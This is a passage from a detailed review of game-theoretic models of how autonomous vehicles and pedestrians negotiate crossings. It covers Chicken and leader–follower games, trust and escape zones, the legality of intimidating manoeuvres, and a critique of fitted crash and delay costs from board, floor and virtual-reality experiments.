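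Legal priority doesn't always determine which equilibrium road users play. In Norway, cyclists must dismount to have priority on a zebra crossing. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, Torkel Bjørnskau's 2017 analysis of cyclists and drivers there found that their behaviour matched an equilibrium that went against the law, in which cyclists ride across and drivers yield.

A regulator can also change the payoffs until only one equilibrium remains. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Umberto Michieli and Leonardo Badia do this for a cyclist at a zebra crossing who can yield, walk or ride. With a human driver, the game has two pure equilibria: the cyclist yields in one and the driver stops in the other. An automated vehicle does better by stopping whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist always rides. Michieli and Badia then add a fine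 of 15 points for crossing in front of the vehicle. If the vehicle stops, the cyclist now gets 15 from yielding, 5 from riding and 0 from walking. If the vehicle keeps going, crossing is disastrous. The cyclist therefore always yields and the vehicle always goes. This result depends on payoffs that Michieli and Badia chose by hand and on the assumption that the fine is always enforced.

### Who gets to lead

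In a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. If the car leads, the pedestrian will yield if the car goes and walk if it yields, so the car's best choice is to go. Likewise, the pedestrian goes if the pedestrian leads. Either way the game has a single solution, with no randomising and no collisions.

Camara and colleagues describe a model of this kind by Johora and Müller, in which the car and the pedestrian can each continue or slow down, and the pedestrian can also step aside. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) treat traffic at a junction as several leader–follower pairs at once and account for common traffic rules.

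Choosing the leader amounts to choosing the equilibrium. If both players think they are leading, they collide, as in the first mismatch above. Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken*, which summarises the strategist Thomas Schelling, explains that a player wins by committing to stay the course, which turns the simultaneous game into a sequential one, and that the opponent has to know about the commitment. Such a commitment is difficult for a car that can brake and is known to do so.

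A car's stopping distance partly commits it to going first. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, needs 20 metres to stop. In the running example, it is 20 metres from the crossing two seconds before it would arrive. After that it can stop only by braking harder, while a pedestrian on the kerb can still stop within a step. Late in the approach the car is therefore the natural leader, and a pedestrian who wants to lead has to step out earlier.

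Michieli and Badia's jaywalking model gives the pedestrian the lead in this way. They call it an entry game, the economists' name for a newcomer deciding whether to enter a market. For a car at 10 metres per second, their formulas work out as follows:

| Car's distance | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|
| More than about 27 metres | Crosses | Keeps going |
| About 18 to 27 metres | Crosses | Brakes |
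| Less than about 18 metres | Stays on the pavement | Keeps going |

The middle row shows what the pedestrian gains from moving first. The car would have reached the crossing point first, but the pedestrian knows that it can brake in time and will, because it moves second and a collision is worse for it than a delay. The entry game therefore avoids the selection problem by assuming the behaviour that freezes the vehicle.

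Michieli and Badia simulated a million encounters and found that pedestrians crossed more often in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. They set the average speed at 30 kilometres per hour for automated vehicles and 50 for human drivers, and gave the human drivers a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, so the result reflects slower traffic as well as better reactions. In another run, with varying driver reaction times, the pedestrian expected a faster reaction than the driver's about 3% of the time, and 0.036% of encounters ended in an accident.

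### Reading the choice from motion

A car could also infer which equilibrium a pedestrian is playing from how they move. Camara and colleagues note that road users range from timid pedestrians who yield to everyone to people late for a meeting, and that others can learn something about which kind a road user is by seeing them speed up or slow down.

Suppose a car starts sixteen squares from the crossing and thinks the pedestrian is equally likely to be someone who always goes, someone who always yields, or someone who plays the mixed equilibrium of Sequential Chicken with a crash cost of 100 turns. If the pedestrian goes FAST once, the car can rule out the person who always yields. It learns little about which of the other two it faces, because a pedestrian playing the mixed strategy goes FAST 91% of the time at that distance. If both players go FAST for three turns, the chance that the pedestrian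 always goes rises to about 72%, and after a fourth turn it is about 84%. The car is then eight squares away and would do better to yield than to toss a coin.

This method needs a memory of past choices, which Sequential Chicken leaves out. Soni and Fox programmed their vehicle to decide from the current state alone, so it treats a pedestrian who has gone FAST four times the same as one who has just appeared at that distance. This is justified in equilibrium, where a player who mixes chooses at random each turn, independently of earlier turns, so past choices don't predict later ones. That assumption is poor if some pedestrians are more determined than others.

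Pedestrians can exploit a car that keeps track of their earlier steps. Once they know that four quick steps will make it yield, even those who would have waited can take them. The car's estimate was sound for pedestrians who didn't know about the method, but knowing about it changes how they walk.

### When one side has more to lose

Soni and Fox take from the 2018 paper the result that a stronger player yields less while the weaker player's yielding stays the same. This does not fit the mixed equilibrium, where each player's payoffs determine the other player's behaviour. The mixed equilibrium can produce odd results. In Michieli and Badia's example, the collision penalty is 500 for the cyclist and 200 for the human driver, yet the cyclist rides out 6.3% of the time and the driver keeps going only 2.7% of the time.

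Meta-strategy convergence can give a different answer. In the single game, if the car's crash cost stays at 300 seconds and the pedestrian's rises to 3,000, the mixed equilibrium has different probabilities for the two players. All three equilibria are then asymmetric, so the planner can't remove every asymmetric equilibrium, because none would be left. It can still remove the mixed one as dominated. With equal weights on the other two, each player again goes half the time, and fictitious play starts with both yielding.

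This time the players do not keep making the same choice. The car is willing to go once the pedestrian's share of "go" drops below 1%, but the pedestrian is willing to go only once the car's share drops below 0.1%. After 99 rounds the car goes and the pedestrian yields. The car's share of "go" then rises while the pedestrian's keeps falling, so neither player ever changes again. The lecture slides *learning equilibria* state the general result that once fictitious play reaches a strict equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching, it stays there.

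| | Car goes | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal crash costs, mixed equilibrium | 1% | 1% |
| Pedestrian's crash cost ten times higher, mixed equilibrium | 0.1% | 1% |
| Pedestrian's crash cost ten times higher, fictitious play | 100% | 0% |

The selection rule therefore explains the first half of what Soni and Fox report, that the stronger side yields less and wins more often. It explains the second half only roughly, since the pedestrian's chance of yielding rises from 99% to 100%. The change is much larger three grid squares from the crossing, where the same procedure takes the weaker player from yielding about half the time to always yielding. It also makes the stronger player certain to win, whereas Soni and Fox describe the stronger player's chances as increasing.

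Part of the mismatch may come from how the players are labelled, since lowering the car's crash cost also changes only one player's behaviour in the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian's. A planner that kept the mixed equilibrium would therefore expect pedestrians to become bolder when the car's crash cost is lower, while one that ran fictitious play from equal weights would expect them to wait.

The fictitious-play answer seems closer to everyday experience, but with equal delays, the player with the lower crash cost always goes first, however small the difference. If the pedestrian's crash cost is 3,000 seconds, a car with a crash cost of 2,999 seconds always goes and one with 3,001 always yields. Road users do not know each other's costs, so two strangers whose estimates differ slightly could each conclude that they should go.

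The car is also not obviously the stronger player. Its body protects its passengers, but its designers can include harm to the pedestrian in the car's crash penalty. Michieli and Badia set the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 500 for an automated vehicle and 400 for a human driver, because society accepts machine errors less readily. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* makes the related argument that pedestrians gain an advantage because they know the automated car will be sober, attentive and law-abiding. If a careful designer gives the car a higher crash penalty than the pedestrian's, and their delays are equal, the car yields every time under the selection rule.

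## The threat of a collision and milder substitutes

If other road users know that a car will always yield, they can always go first. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018; first published online in 2016) uses game theory to analyse who yields at crosswalks. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, Millard-Ball first modelled a pedestrian facing a car with a human driver, and the pedestrian gave way. When he replaced that car with a self-driving one, the pedestrian crossed first.

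Human drivers can win such contests without being aggressive. Stepping out is worthwhile for a pedestrian only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below *d*/*C*, where *d* is the delay from waiting and *C* is the harm from a crash, measured in seconds of delay. With a delay of 3 seconds and a crash harm of 3 million, that threshold is one in a million. Suppose one driver in 10,000 is drunk or looking at a phone. The expected harm from stepping out is then 300 seconds, so the pedestrian waits, although the other 9,999 drivers would have braked. If an automated car fails to stop only once in ten million times, the expected harm is 0.3 seconds and the pedestrian goes.

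In his summary for Planetizen, Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan in 2050 gridlocked by pedestrians who cross at will, while children play basketball on residential streets. Cyclists ride in the middle of the lane, and automated cars cut in front of each other because the other car will brake. He sees a possible benefit, since slower cars could shift trips to walking and cycling. According to UC Santa Cruz, he also expects the cars' weak bargaining position to slow their adoption.

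### What holds pedestrians back

Millard-Ball limits the claim to places where the car can see the pedestrian and has room to brake. Automated minibuses in France and Greece also had less trouble than he forecast. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, report that after a few days of watching the minibuses, people deliberately stepped in front of them about once every three hours. This was a nuisance but did not bring the buses to a standstill. The trials were a novelty, though, and people who live with such vehicles for years may learn more.

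Pedestrians may also doubt that the car will stop. In some of the scenarios that Camara and colleagues tested in virtual reality, most participants did not expect it to. The virtual car could only slow down, so this result shows that participants were cautious, but not how long their caution would last around cars that do stop. By the arithmetic above, pedestrians will wait if they suspect that the car fails to stop for more than one person in a million.

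Planners could restrain pedestrians through law or street design. Millard-Ball mentions removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and enforcing jaywalking rules more strictly. Stricter enforcement would need a new law in Great Britain, where it is not generally an offence to cross the road away from a designated crossing. Where jaywalking is an offence, a fine could work even if the police rarely impose it. For somebody who values an hour at £15, three seconds are worth a little over a penny, so a £50 fine outweighs the wait if it follows more than one crossing in 4,000. Automated cars carry cameras and could report a far larger share of crossings, but this would reduce privacy. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* cites reports that Shenzhen, in China, has tried using facial recognition to identify and fine jaywalkers.

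Because a three-second wait costs a pedestrian only about a penny, courtesy could be enough to make many people wait. Anybody who minds holding up a stranger even slightly will do so. But the car's progress depends on the least courteous people it meets. If it passes ten pedestrians a minute and one in twenty pushes in front, it has to stop every two minutes on average. It would be slow in a busy centre, but still far from Millard-Ball's gridlock.

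### Replacing a rare harm with a frequent one

Sequential Chicken restores the threat by keeping a small chance of a real collision. In *Space Invaders*, Camara and Fox (2020) reject programming a vehicle this way as unethical and illegal. They propose keeping the average penalty the same but replacing a few collisions with many small penalties, namely the discomfort people feel when somebody comes too close.

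The anthropologist Edward Hall coined the term proxemics for the study of such distances. In the 1960s he described four zones around a person: intimate (up to about 0.45 metres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public (beyond that). Camara and Fox suggest that people evolved to feel a real penalty when a collision is possible, so a car could penalise a pedestrian without touching them.

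There is a limit to how mild the penalty can be. A pedestrian will wait only if the average penalty for stepping out, whatever form it takes, exceeds the delay from waiting. If the delay is 3 seconds and the pedestrian finds discomfort as bad as losing 6 seconds, the car has to cause discomfort more than half the time. If discomfort is only as bad as losing 2 seconds, the pedestrian will cross even if the car causes it every time. Soni and Fox think discomfort may explain why the people who crossed in front of their real vehicle behaved as though a collision were only as bad as losing 3 seconds, which is right at the limit in this example.

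Camara and Fox estimated pedestrians' discomfort from their behavior. A pedestrian who waits for a car to pass must find crossing in front of it worse than waiting, and one who crosses must find crossing better. They compared several curves relating discomfort to distance, using 58 encounters staged with actors as pedestrians and drivers, and 48 real ones at a German crosswalk. In both sets, the best fit was a hyperbola, in which halving the distance doubles the discomfort.

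Suppose a pedestrian is just willing to cross 20 metres in front of a car moving at 5 metres per second. Waiting for it to pass would take 4 seconds, so the discomfort of crossing at 20 metres is equivalent to a 4-second wait. If discomfort is inversely proportional to distance, it is equivalent to 8 seconds at 10 metres and 16 at 5 metres, which is enough to deter most people.

These figures probably overstate what an automated car could achieve, because the drivers in the data were human and pedestrians keep away from human drivers partly to avoid being hit. If people come to trust that automated cars will brake, that part of their discomfort should fade, and nobody knows how much would remain.

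The curve also ignores speed, though Camara and Fox point out that a car 10 metres away is more alarming at 10 metres per second than at 1 metre per second. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) describes hallway trials by Jafari and Liu with e-scooters and walkers. The walkers' comfort was related to the projected time to collision, most strongly when that time was very short.

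### Crash, trust and escape zones

Camara and Fox also ask when a pedestrian has to rely on the car. They define a "physical trust requirement", which exists whenever the car's next decision affects what happens to the pedestrian and the pedestrian can do nothing about it. It is a fact about positions and speeds, whatever the pedestrian feels. For a pedestrian about to cross, it divides the car's distance into three zones:

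- In the crash zone, the car is too close to stop and the pedestrian too slow to get clear.
- In the trust zone, the car can still stop but the pedestrian cannot get clear without its help.
- In the escape zone, the pedestrian can cross before the car arrives.

Two distances mark the boundaries:

crash distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*)

escape distance = *vs* + *vw*/*u*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* its driver's reaction time, *μ* the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The pedestrian has reaction time *s* and walking speed *u*, and must cross a strip of width *w*. The crash distance is the car's stopping distance. The escape distance is how far the car travels while the pedestrian reacts and crosses.

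The car in the running example travels at 10 metres per second and the pedestrian walks at 1.4. Camara and Fox's other values are a 2-metre strip, reaction times of 1 second for the driver and 1.5 for the pedestrian, and a friction coefficient of 1, which corresponds to emergency braking on a good dry road. The crash distance is 10 + 5.1 = 15.1 metres and the escape distance is 15 + 14.3 = 29.3 metres. The trust zone is the 14 metres in between, which the car covers in 1.4 seconds.

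| Car at 10 metres per second | Crash distance | Escape distance | Depth of trust zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, emergency braking | 15 m | 29 m | 14 m |
| The same, pedestrian distracted (1 second slower) | 15 m | 39 m | 24 m |
| Automated car reacting in 0.2 seconds, emergency braking | 7 m | 29 m | 22 m |
| The same automated car, braking gently at 2.5 m/s² | 22 m | 29 m | 7 m |

In a 2025 paper on these zones, Camara and Fox describe the trust zone as a place of power. A driver there can begin a harmful action and still stop it in time, which gives the driver something to bargain with. In the crash zone, it is too late for either side to change the outcome. A planner can therefore press a pedestrian without risking a collision only in the trust zone. A car that reacts faster than a human driver has more room to do this, as long as its passengers accept hard braking.

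Camara and Fox's main evidence for the zones is that they resemble Hall's. If the "car" moves at a walking pace of 1.1 metres per second, the formulas give boundaries at 1.16 and 3.65 metres, close to the outer edges of his personal and social zones. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Extending Quantitative Proxemics and Trust to HRI*, adapted the formulas to two walkers, who can stop at once, and reduced the error from 4% to 1%. But they chose the walkers' reaction time, speed and width to fit Hall's distances, and two boundaries are easy to match with three adjustable numbers. The fit also needs each walker to be 1.19 metres wide, whereas the 2025 paper uses 0.9 metres. Hall's distances are therefore compatible with this explanation, but it did not predict them.

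The formulas did less well on traffic. In the staged encounters they predicted a trust zone of 7 to 15 metres, but the observed zone was 14 to 45 metres. Pedestrians all waited when the car was closer than that and all crossed when it was farther away. At the German crosswalk the predicted zone was 6 to 17 metres and the observed zone was 10 to 31. Camara and Fox attribute the gap to their simplifications, such as using average speeds. Pedestrians may also want two or three times the margin that physics requires. The observed boundaries are rough because each depends on the most extreme person in the sample.

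Later papers changed the shape of the zones. *A kinematic model generates non-circular human proxemics zones* (Camara and Fox, 2023) accounts for which way a person is facing. Someone who has to turn before getting out of the way needs more time. A quarter turn takes about 1.6 seconds at the model's turning speed of one radian per second, which adds nearly 16 metres to the escape distance when a car is approaching at 10 metres per second. The outer boundary extends further in front of the person than behind, because a walker keeps moving forward while reacting.

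The 2025 paper added the inner boundary. Camara and Fox simulated many approach angles and searched for the shortest safe starting distance at each, once with the approaching agent braking and once without. When the simulated person turned while walking and then went straight, the zones were egg-shaped, as several experiments on personal space had found. *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* reports a user study in which people also wanted more distance from a robot that approached from the front. Another study that Camara and Fox cite found that people were less comfortable when robots passed behind them than in front of them.

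None of this changes the numbers for our pedestrian, who is already facing across the road. The shape of the zones matters more for delivery robots, which meet people from every direction, but a small robot is also less of a threat. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) applies the zones to rovers 30 centimetres tall with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second, and notes that the rovers pose no meaningful collision risk.

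### Horns, lights and creeping forward

Drivers already use mild penalties. Camara and Fox describe driving deliberately close to a pedestrian as a signal to yield, and keeping back as an invitation to cross. They summarise video recordings by Risto and colleagues in which pedestrians on a crosswalk veered away from cars that came right up to its edge, while many other drivers stopped well short. Domeyer and colleagues found that stopping short did not lengthen the encounter overall, so a planner may lose little time by doing so.

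*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* also lists horns, jets of water and video billboards that shame the pedestrian. China's Hubei province has reportedly sprayed jaywalkers with water. The car can impose these penalties after it has stopped, when there is no danger of a collision. But they can also penalise people who waited, because everybody in the street hears a horn.

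Britain's Highway Code discourages most of the options. It tells drivers never to sound the horn aggressively, not to flash their headlights to intimidate anyone, and not to harass people at pedestrian crossings by revving the engine or edging forward. Drivers may use the horn to warn an inattentive pedestrian, but the Code treats using it to punish a pedestrian for going first as bad driving.

### Whether a planner may threaten people

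Drivers still owe care to pedestrians who don't have priority. In Great Britain it is an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for other road users, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Careful drivers sometimes hold their speed when a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and nobody objects. But a manoeuvre designed to make pedestrians fear being hit comes close to assault, which in English law can be committed without contact, by intentionally or recklessly making someone expect immediate unlawful force.

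Camara and Fox write that if programmers decide in advance that the car will sometimes hit people, a death might count as murder rather than an accident. They say the legal status of smaller penalties is unclear, and report that the UK Law Commission considered Sequential Chicken in its work on automated vehicles. The closest precedent they give is Facebook's experiment of showing some users sadder news without their consent, which drew wide criticism in 2014.

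Product liability is a separate problem because the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and counts it as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, but not passing discomfort. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For a planner that sometimes doesn't brake, the obvious alternative is one that always brakes when a collision threatens, and the software's own table shows how often it was designed not to brake.

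Camara and Fox defend the milder version by arguing that human drivers already make credible threats routinely, and some of these end in collisions, so cars that only invade a pedestrian's personal space would be safer. They also count the delay that assertive pedestrians cause passengers. The comparison is fair if the automated car replaces an aggressive driver. But a manufacturer can also choose a car that always yields, and a car that invades personal space leaves the pedestrian worse off and the passenger better off than that car would.

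Threats also work only on people who notice them, understand them and can act on them. A small child, a blind pedestrian or someone wearing headphones may step out anyway and be penalised without having ignored any warning. A planner could try to recognise such people and spare them, but it would have to rely on their appearance. Camara and Fox warn that predicting behaviour from age, gender or clothing may conflict with equality law, and that models of individual pedestrians raise data-protection issues.

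Competition between companies could make the penalties grow, because a company whose cars frightened people slightly more would offer slightly faster rides. Camara and Fox suggest that buying a large SUV can similarly be rational because its size intimidates others into yielding, which shortens the owner's journeys. They propose taxes or other penalties on larger vehicles, and a regulator that allowed proxemic threats would also need to cap them.

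### A safety rule above the game

Engineers can limit the game with a separate safety rule, which blocks any proposed action that could lead to a collision. Many automated vehicles already have a simple version, which stops them when a laser sensor detects anything within a short distance. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, has published a more elaborate one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even if the car has the right of way.

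In the running example, such a rule has to act when the car is 15 metres away, the last point at which it can stop with a one-second reaction time. The pedestrian is still about a metre short of the 2-metre strip in front of the car and could easily wait. If the rule assumes that the pedestrian may keep walking, the car has to brake for everyone who approaches the kerb, and it freezes again. If the rule assumes that a pedestrian without priority will stop, the car may continue, after which it can no longer stop in time and has to go first.

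A pedestrian who knows the second rule can beat it by reaching the strip before the car reaches its 15-metre line, which takes a fast walk of nearly 1.9 metres per second. This is easier against a car that can stop more quickly, because the car's threat of a collision is weaker. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds can stop from 7 metres, and the pedestrian can reach the strip by then at an ordinary walking pace.

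The rule also affects earlier moves in the game. If it always makes the car stop before the crash squares of Sequential Chicken, the pedestrian wins the last contested state and so has no reason to slow down before it. If the pedestrian knows this, it makes no difference to them whether the car randomises between SLOW and FAST at a distance.

Soni and Fox saw this happen on a small scale. Their vehicle carried an operator who could cut its power and who made three emergency stops during the trials. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

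The safety rule allows the car to impose penalties that don't involve a collision, such as sounding its horn or stopping late, a few metres away. A pedestrian who has seen the car stop late many times may no longer mind it, and the penalty doesn't deter people who would rather put up with it than wait three seconds.

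## Laboratory games and virtual reality

A planner that plays Sequential Chicken needs to know how much people mind waiting and colliding, which the model does not specify. Between 2018 and 2021, Camara and colleagues tried to estimate both values from how people played the game, first on a board, then on a marked floor, then walking freely, and finally on a virtual road seen through a headset. People seemed to mind a collision less than a moment's delay in the first three studies, but in the headset study they seemed to care only about avoiding a collision.

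### Working back from moves to costs

For any crash cost and time cost, backward induction gives the probability that a player chooses SLOW or FAST in each state. The likelihood of those costs is the product of the probabilities of all the moves people made, which is the chance that players with those costs would make exactly those moves. The best estimate is the pair of costs with the highest likelihood.

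Suppose two players start ten squares from the crossing and stay level until they are six squares away. One of them goes FAST at ten squares and at eight, then SLOW at six. If a crash is as bad as 100 turns of delay, the equilibrium probabilities of her three moves are 47%, 42% and 61%. Their product, 12%, is the likelihood of that crash value given her moves. If a crash is less bad than one turn of delay, she should never go SLOW, because yielding always delays her by a turn and the worst result of going FAST is the crash. Any crash value that low therefore has a likelihood of zero.

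A single slip of attention could rule out the correct crash cost in this way. Camara and colleagues therefore assume that a player makes the model's move with probability 1 − *s* and chooses by coin toss with probability *s*. With *s* at 0.1, the low crash cost gives the SLOW move a 5% chance, which raises the likelihood of the low crash cost from zero to 4.5%. The likelihood of the high crash cost stays at 12%, so the player's three moves favour it by less than three to one. Had the player gone FAST all three times, the likelihoods would be 86% for the low crash cost and 8% for the high one. The method therefore soon assigns a low crash cost to a player who rarely slows down.

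Calculating the likelihood of a pair of costs requires solving the whole game, so the researchers do it only for a sample of pairs. Gaussian process regression then fits a smooth surface through the results, on the assumption that similar costs explain the data about equally well. It also gives a margin of error for the surface between the sampled points. In the floor and headset papers, the researchers treat a thin margin as a sign that their results are significant. But the margin reflects only how well the surface fits the calculated points. It could be just as thin with data from one pair of volunteers, so it does not measure how much another group of people would differ.

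Only the ratio of crash cost to time cost affects play, so a crash cost of 30 with a time cost of 45 is equivalent to 60 with 90. Camara and colleagues saw signs of this in the board game, where the likelihood surfaces appeared to have roughly similar values along lines from the origin. The ratio is the number of turns of delay that a player would accept to avoid a crash.

### The board and the floor

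Sixteen people aged 22 to 48 played the board game in eight pairs. Both counters started ten squares from the crossing. On each turn, the players secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, then showed their cards and moved at the same time. They were instructed to avoid a collision and to be the first to cross, as if commuting to work. After three of these "natural" games, each pair played three more for chocolate. The first player across received two chocolates and the second received one, but neither received any if they collided.

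The chocolate games had more collisions than the natural games and were closer, with an average of 1.1 squares between the first and second players to arrive, against 1.4 in the natural games. Camara and colleagues read the peak of each likelihood surface by eye and placed both at a crash cost of about 0 and a time cost of about 30. Taken literally, these values mean the players did not mind colliding at all, which the researchers found surprising.

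The prizes make the chocolate result less surprising. A player lost one chocolate by coming second and two by colliding, so a collision was only twice as bad as yielding. Two players who cared only about chocolate and used the mixed equilibrium from ten squares away would each win one chocolate on average and collide in a third of their games. Every pair also played the natural games first, so some of the extra collisions may have come from practice or boredom.

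Camara and colleagues also ran a floor game in 2018, with people as the pieces on a board of 0.4-metre squares drawn on an indoor floor. Nine pairs of staff and students from the University of Lincoln's computer science department played five games each. An experimenter called a turn about every two seconds, and the players showed their cards and moved. Even at the FAST speed, they covered 0.4 metres per second, less than a third of an ordinary walking pace.

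The best fit was a crash cost of 30, a time cost of 45 and an *s* of 0.11. A crash was therefore as bad as losing two thirds of a turn, or about 1.3 seconds. With these values the game is no longer Chicken. Yielding loses 45 and crashing loses 30, so both players should go FAST on every turn and collide every time.

With these costs the model amounts to "always go FAST, with some errors", so the low value of *s* mostly shows that people usually chose FAST. Camara and colleagues took it as evidence that the model describes real negotiations well. They also read *s* as the share of mistaken moves, although a coin toss gives the right move half the time. Their formula for two players gives a random pair of moves a probability of 1/2, where two separate coin tosses would give 1/4. The 11% is therefore only a rough guide to how often people departed from the model.

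### Walking freely

In their 2020 study, Camara and colleagues dropped the cards and turns. Nine pairs started six metres from the crossing point, set off on the word "go" and walked at whatever speed they liked while a laser scanner recorded them. The tracking software missed some people and detected others who were not there. Only 14 of the 45 games, from six of the pairs, had complete tracks for both players.

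The fit gave a penalty of 220 for a crash and 465 for each turn of delay, again with an *s* of 0.11. A crash was therefore as bad as losing a little under half a turn, or about 0.04 seconds, since a turn on this grid lasted 0.09 seconds.

Some of this probably comes from how the study sorted speeds. On its grid, a FAST player should cover 2.2 metres per second, a running pace, but the study counted anything above 1 metre per second as FAST. Somebody who slowed from 1.4 to 1.1 metres per second to let the other person through would count as FAST the whole time, and so would look like a player who never gives way.

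### A car in a headset

Participants in the headset study encountered the virtual car described earlier while walking in a real space of about six metres by three. In the first experiment, they started about four metres from the crossing point, with the car 40 metres away on their right, and were told to cross as they would in everyday life. They were not told that the car was automated, so the results show how people respond to a car rather than what they think of driverless cars.

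Camara and colleagues ran three experiments:

| Experiment | People | Scene | Vehicle's slow speed | Interactions | Pedestrian crossed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Road, ordinary car | 15 km/h | 55 | 6 (11%) |
| 2 | 9 | Road, ordinary car | 15 km/h | 130 | 12 (9%) |
| 3 | 6 | Narrow park path, one-person pod | 4 km/h | 88 | 30 (34%) |

In the first experiment, people usually slowed soon after seeing the car and let it pass. The few crossings mostly came in later trials, from people used to how the car drove. The early slowing was sensible, though Camara and colleagues describe it as a departure from optimal play. A pedestrian who set off at the same moment as the car and walked at 1.4 metres per second would clear a two-metre strip about half a second before the car arrived at full speed, a margin few people would accept on a real road.

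Camara and colleagues attribute the extra crossings in the third experiment to the vehicle's lower slow speed. This is plausible, since a vehicle that slows to walking pace gives people much more time to cross. But the scene and the vehicle also changed, and only six people took part, with about 15 interactions each. Two people who always crossed and four who never did would produce about 30 crossings.

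All three experiments gave the same fit, with a crash cost of 330 and a time cost of 0. Camara and colleagues conclude that people behaved similarly in both settings, although the share who crossed first had more than tripled. In principle both can be true, because people with the same preferences should cross more often in front of a slower vehicle, and fitting a game is meant to separate preferences from circumstances. But this fit could not have detected much of a change in preferences, because it was already at the end of the scale.

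### Why a time cost of zero gives no ratio

The 2021 article interprets the fit to mean that participants valued avoiding a crash 330 times as much as saving a 0.02-second turn, which would make a crash as bad as 6.6 seconds of delay. But the fitted penalties were 330 for a crash and 0 for lost time, so their ratio is undefined. If waiting carries no penalty, a player should behave the same way whether the crash penalty is 1, 330 or a million. The likelihood should therefore be equal for every crash penalty above zero, and the peak at 330 probably comes from the smoothing or from the way the computer solved the games.

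Camara and colleagues partly recognise this. They note that the curve flattens beyond a crash cost of about 300, and that their data may not distinguish a crash cost of 330 from an infinite one. More data would not help while the time cost stays at zero.

Even with a time cost of zero, the model's players don't always yield, because they would arrive together and crash if both went SLOW the whole way. Each player's only aim is then to do the opposite of the other, and far from the crossing the mixed equilibrium has them going SLOW about 62% of the time. This is about as cautious as the model gets at that distance, and the people in the headset were more cautious. The fit treated the difference as random moves, which raised *s* to 0.32 in the second experiment and 0.21 in the third.

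A simpler explanation is that most participants were playing the "car first" equilibrium, in which the pedestrian waits and the car goes. Meta-strategy convergence discards that equilibrium when the players have equal costs, so the fit cannot return it. A pedestrian who follows it will wait whenever they mind a crash more than the delay, so their waiting gives only a lower limit on how much they mind being hit.

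### Why the answers reversed

Camara and colleagues offer three reasons for the low crash costs in the floor game. People knew that a university laboratory was safe, they may have treated the game as a race, and bumping into a fellow volunteer is less unpleasant than bumping into a stranger. Soni and Fox suggest another reason, that people feel uncomfortable coming close to somebody, which would appear in the fit as many mild collisions. Players also met the same partner five or six times in a row, so they could take turns or retaliate for an earlier push, which the model doesn't allow for.

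The headset removed several of these influences at once. The other player became a car, and a collision with it was frightening. Camara and colleagues argue that this made the behaviour more realistic, and they are probably right that people took the car more seriously than a classmate. But the experimenters also changed the instructions. They asked people to be first across in the board game, to pass as soon as possible in the floor and walking games, and to behave normally in the headset study. Some of the change from hurrying to waiting may therefore come from the instructions. A study that gave both kinds of instruction in the same headset could separate their effect from that of the headset.

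Headsets may also make people more cautious than they are in the street. *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a simpler task. Two cars came past at 30 or 50 kilometres per hour, between one and five seconds apart, and participants stepped forward if they would have crossed between them. Separate groups of 30 did this on a test track, in a room with the scene projected on its walls, and in the same model of headset that Camara and colleagues used. People accepted 47.5% of the gaps on the track, 45.0% in the projection room and 36.0% in the headset.

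The track was near Munich and both simulators were in Versailles, so national habits could explain part of the difference between the track and the simulators, but not the difference between the two simulators. The cars' speed also had a significant effect on how often people accepted a gap in both simulators, but not on the track. Schneider and colleagues report that earlier comparisons disagree. One found that people accepted more gaps in virtual reality than on a real road or track, and another found that they were less willing to cross. Virtual reality is already common in pedestrian research, and *Virtually the same* (Schneider and Bengler, 2020) surveys 87 studies that use it.

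A third problem is the unit of measurement. Camara and colleagues compare the experiments by the number of turns that a crash is worth, but a turn lasted two seconds on the floor and 0.02 seconds in the first headset experiment. Their 2019 analysis of the headset experiment gives a ratio that can be converted, with a crash cost of 60 and a time cost of 8. *Examining Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions in Virtual Reality* (Camara, Dickinson and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figures.

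| Study | Length of a turn | Crash cost and time cost | Turns of delay that a crash is worth | The same in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor game | 2 s | 30 and 45 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Walking freely | 0.09 s | 220 and 465 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Headset, 2019 analysis | 0.02 s | 60 and 8 | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| Headset, 2021 analysis | 0.02 s | 330 and 0 | No ratio | No figure |

Headset participants in the 2019 analysis were eleven times as averse to a crash as the floor players if the aversion is measured in turns, but only about a ninth as averse if it is measured in seconds. Neither comparison is reliable, because the model makes the loser's delay shorter when turns are shorter. A fit that counts a real wait of a second or more as 0.02 seconds will produce a proportionally small crash cost.

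The 2019 and 2021 analyses also show how unstable the fit is. Both describe 55 interactions with 11 people aged 19 to 37, ten of them men. The 2019 analysis reports nine successful crossings and a crash cost of 7.5 turns, while the 2021 analysis reports six successful crossings and no finite crash cost.

### Asking people which car they prefer

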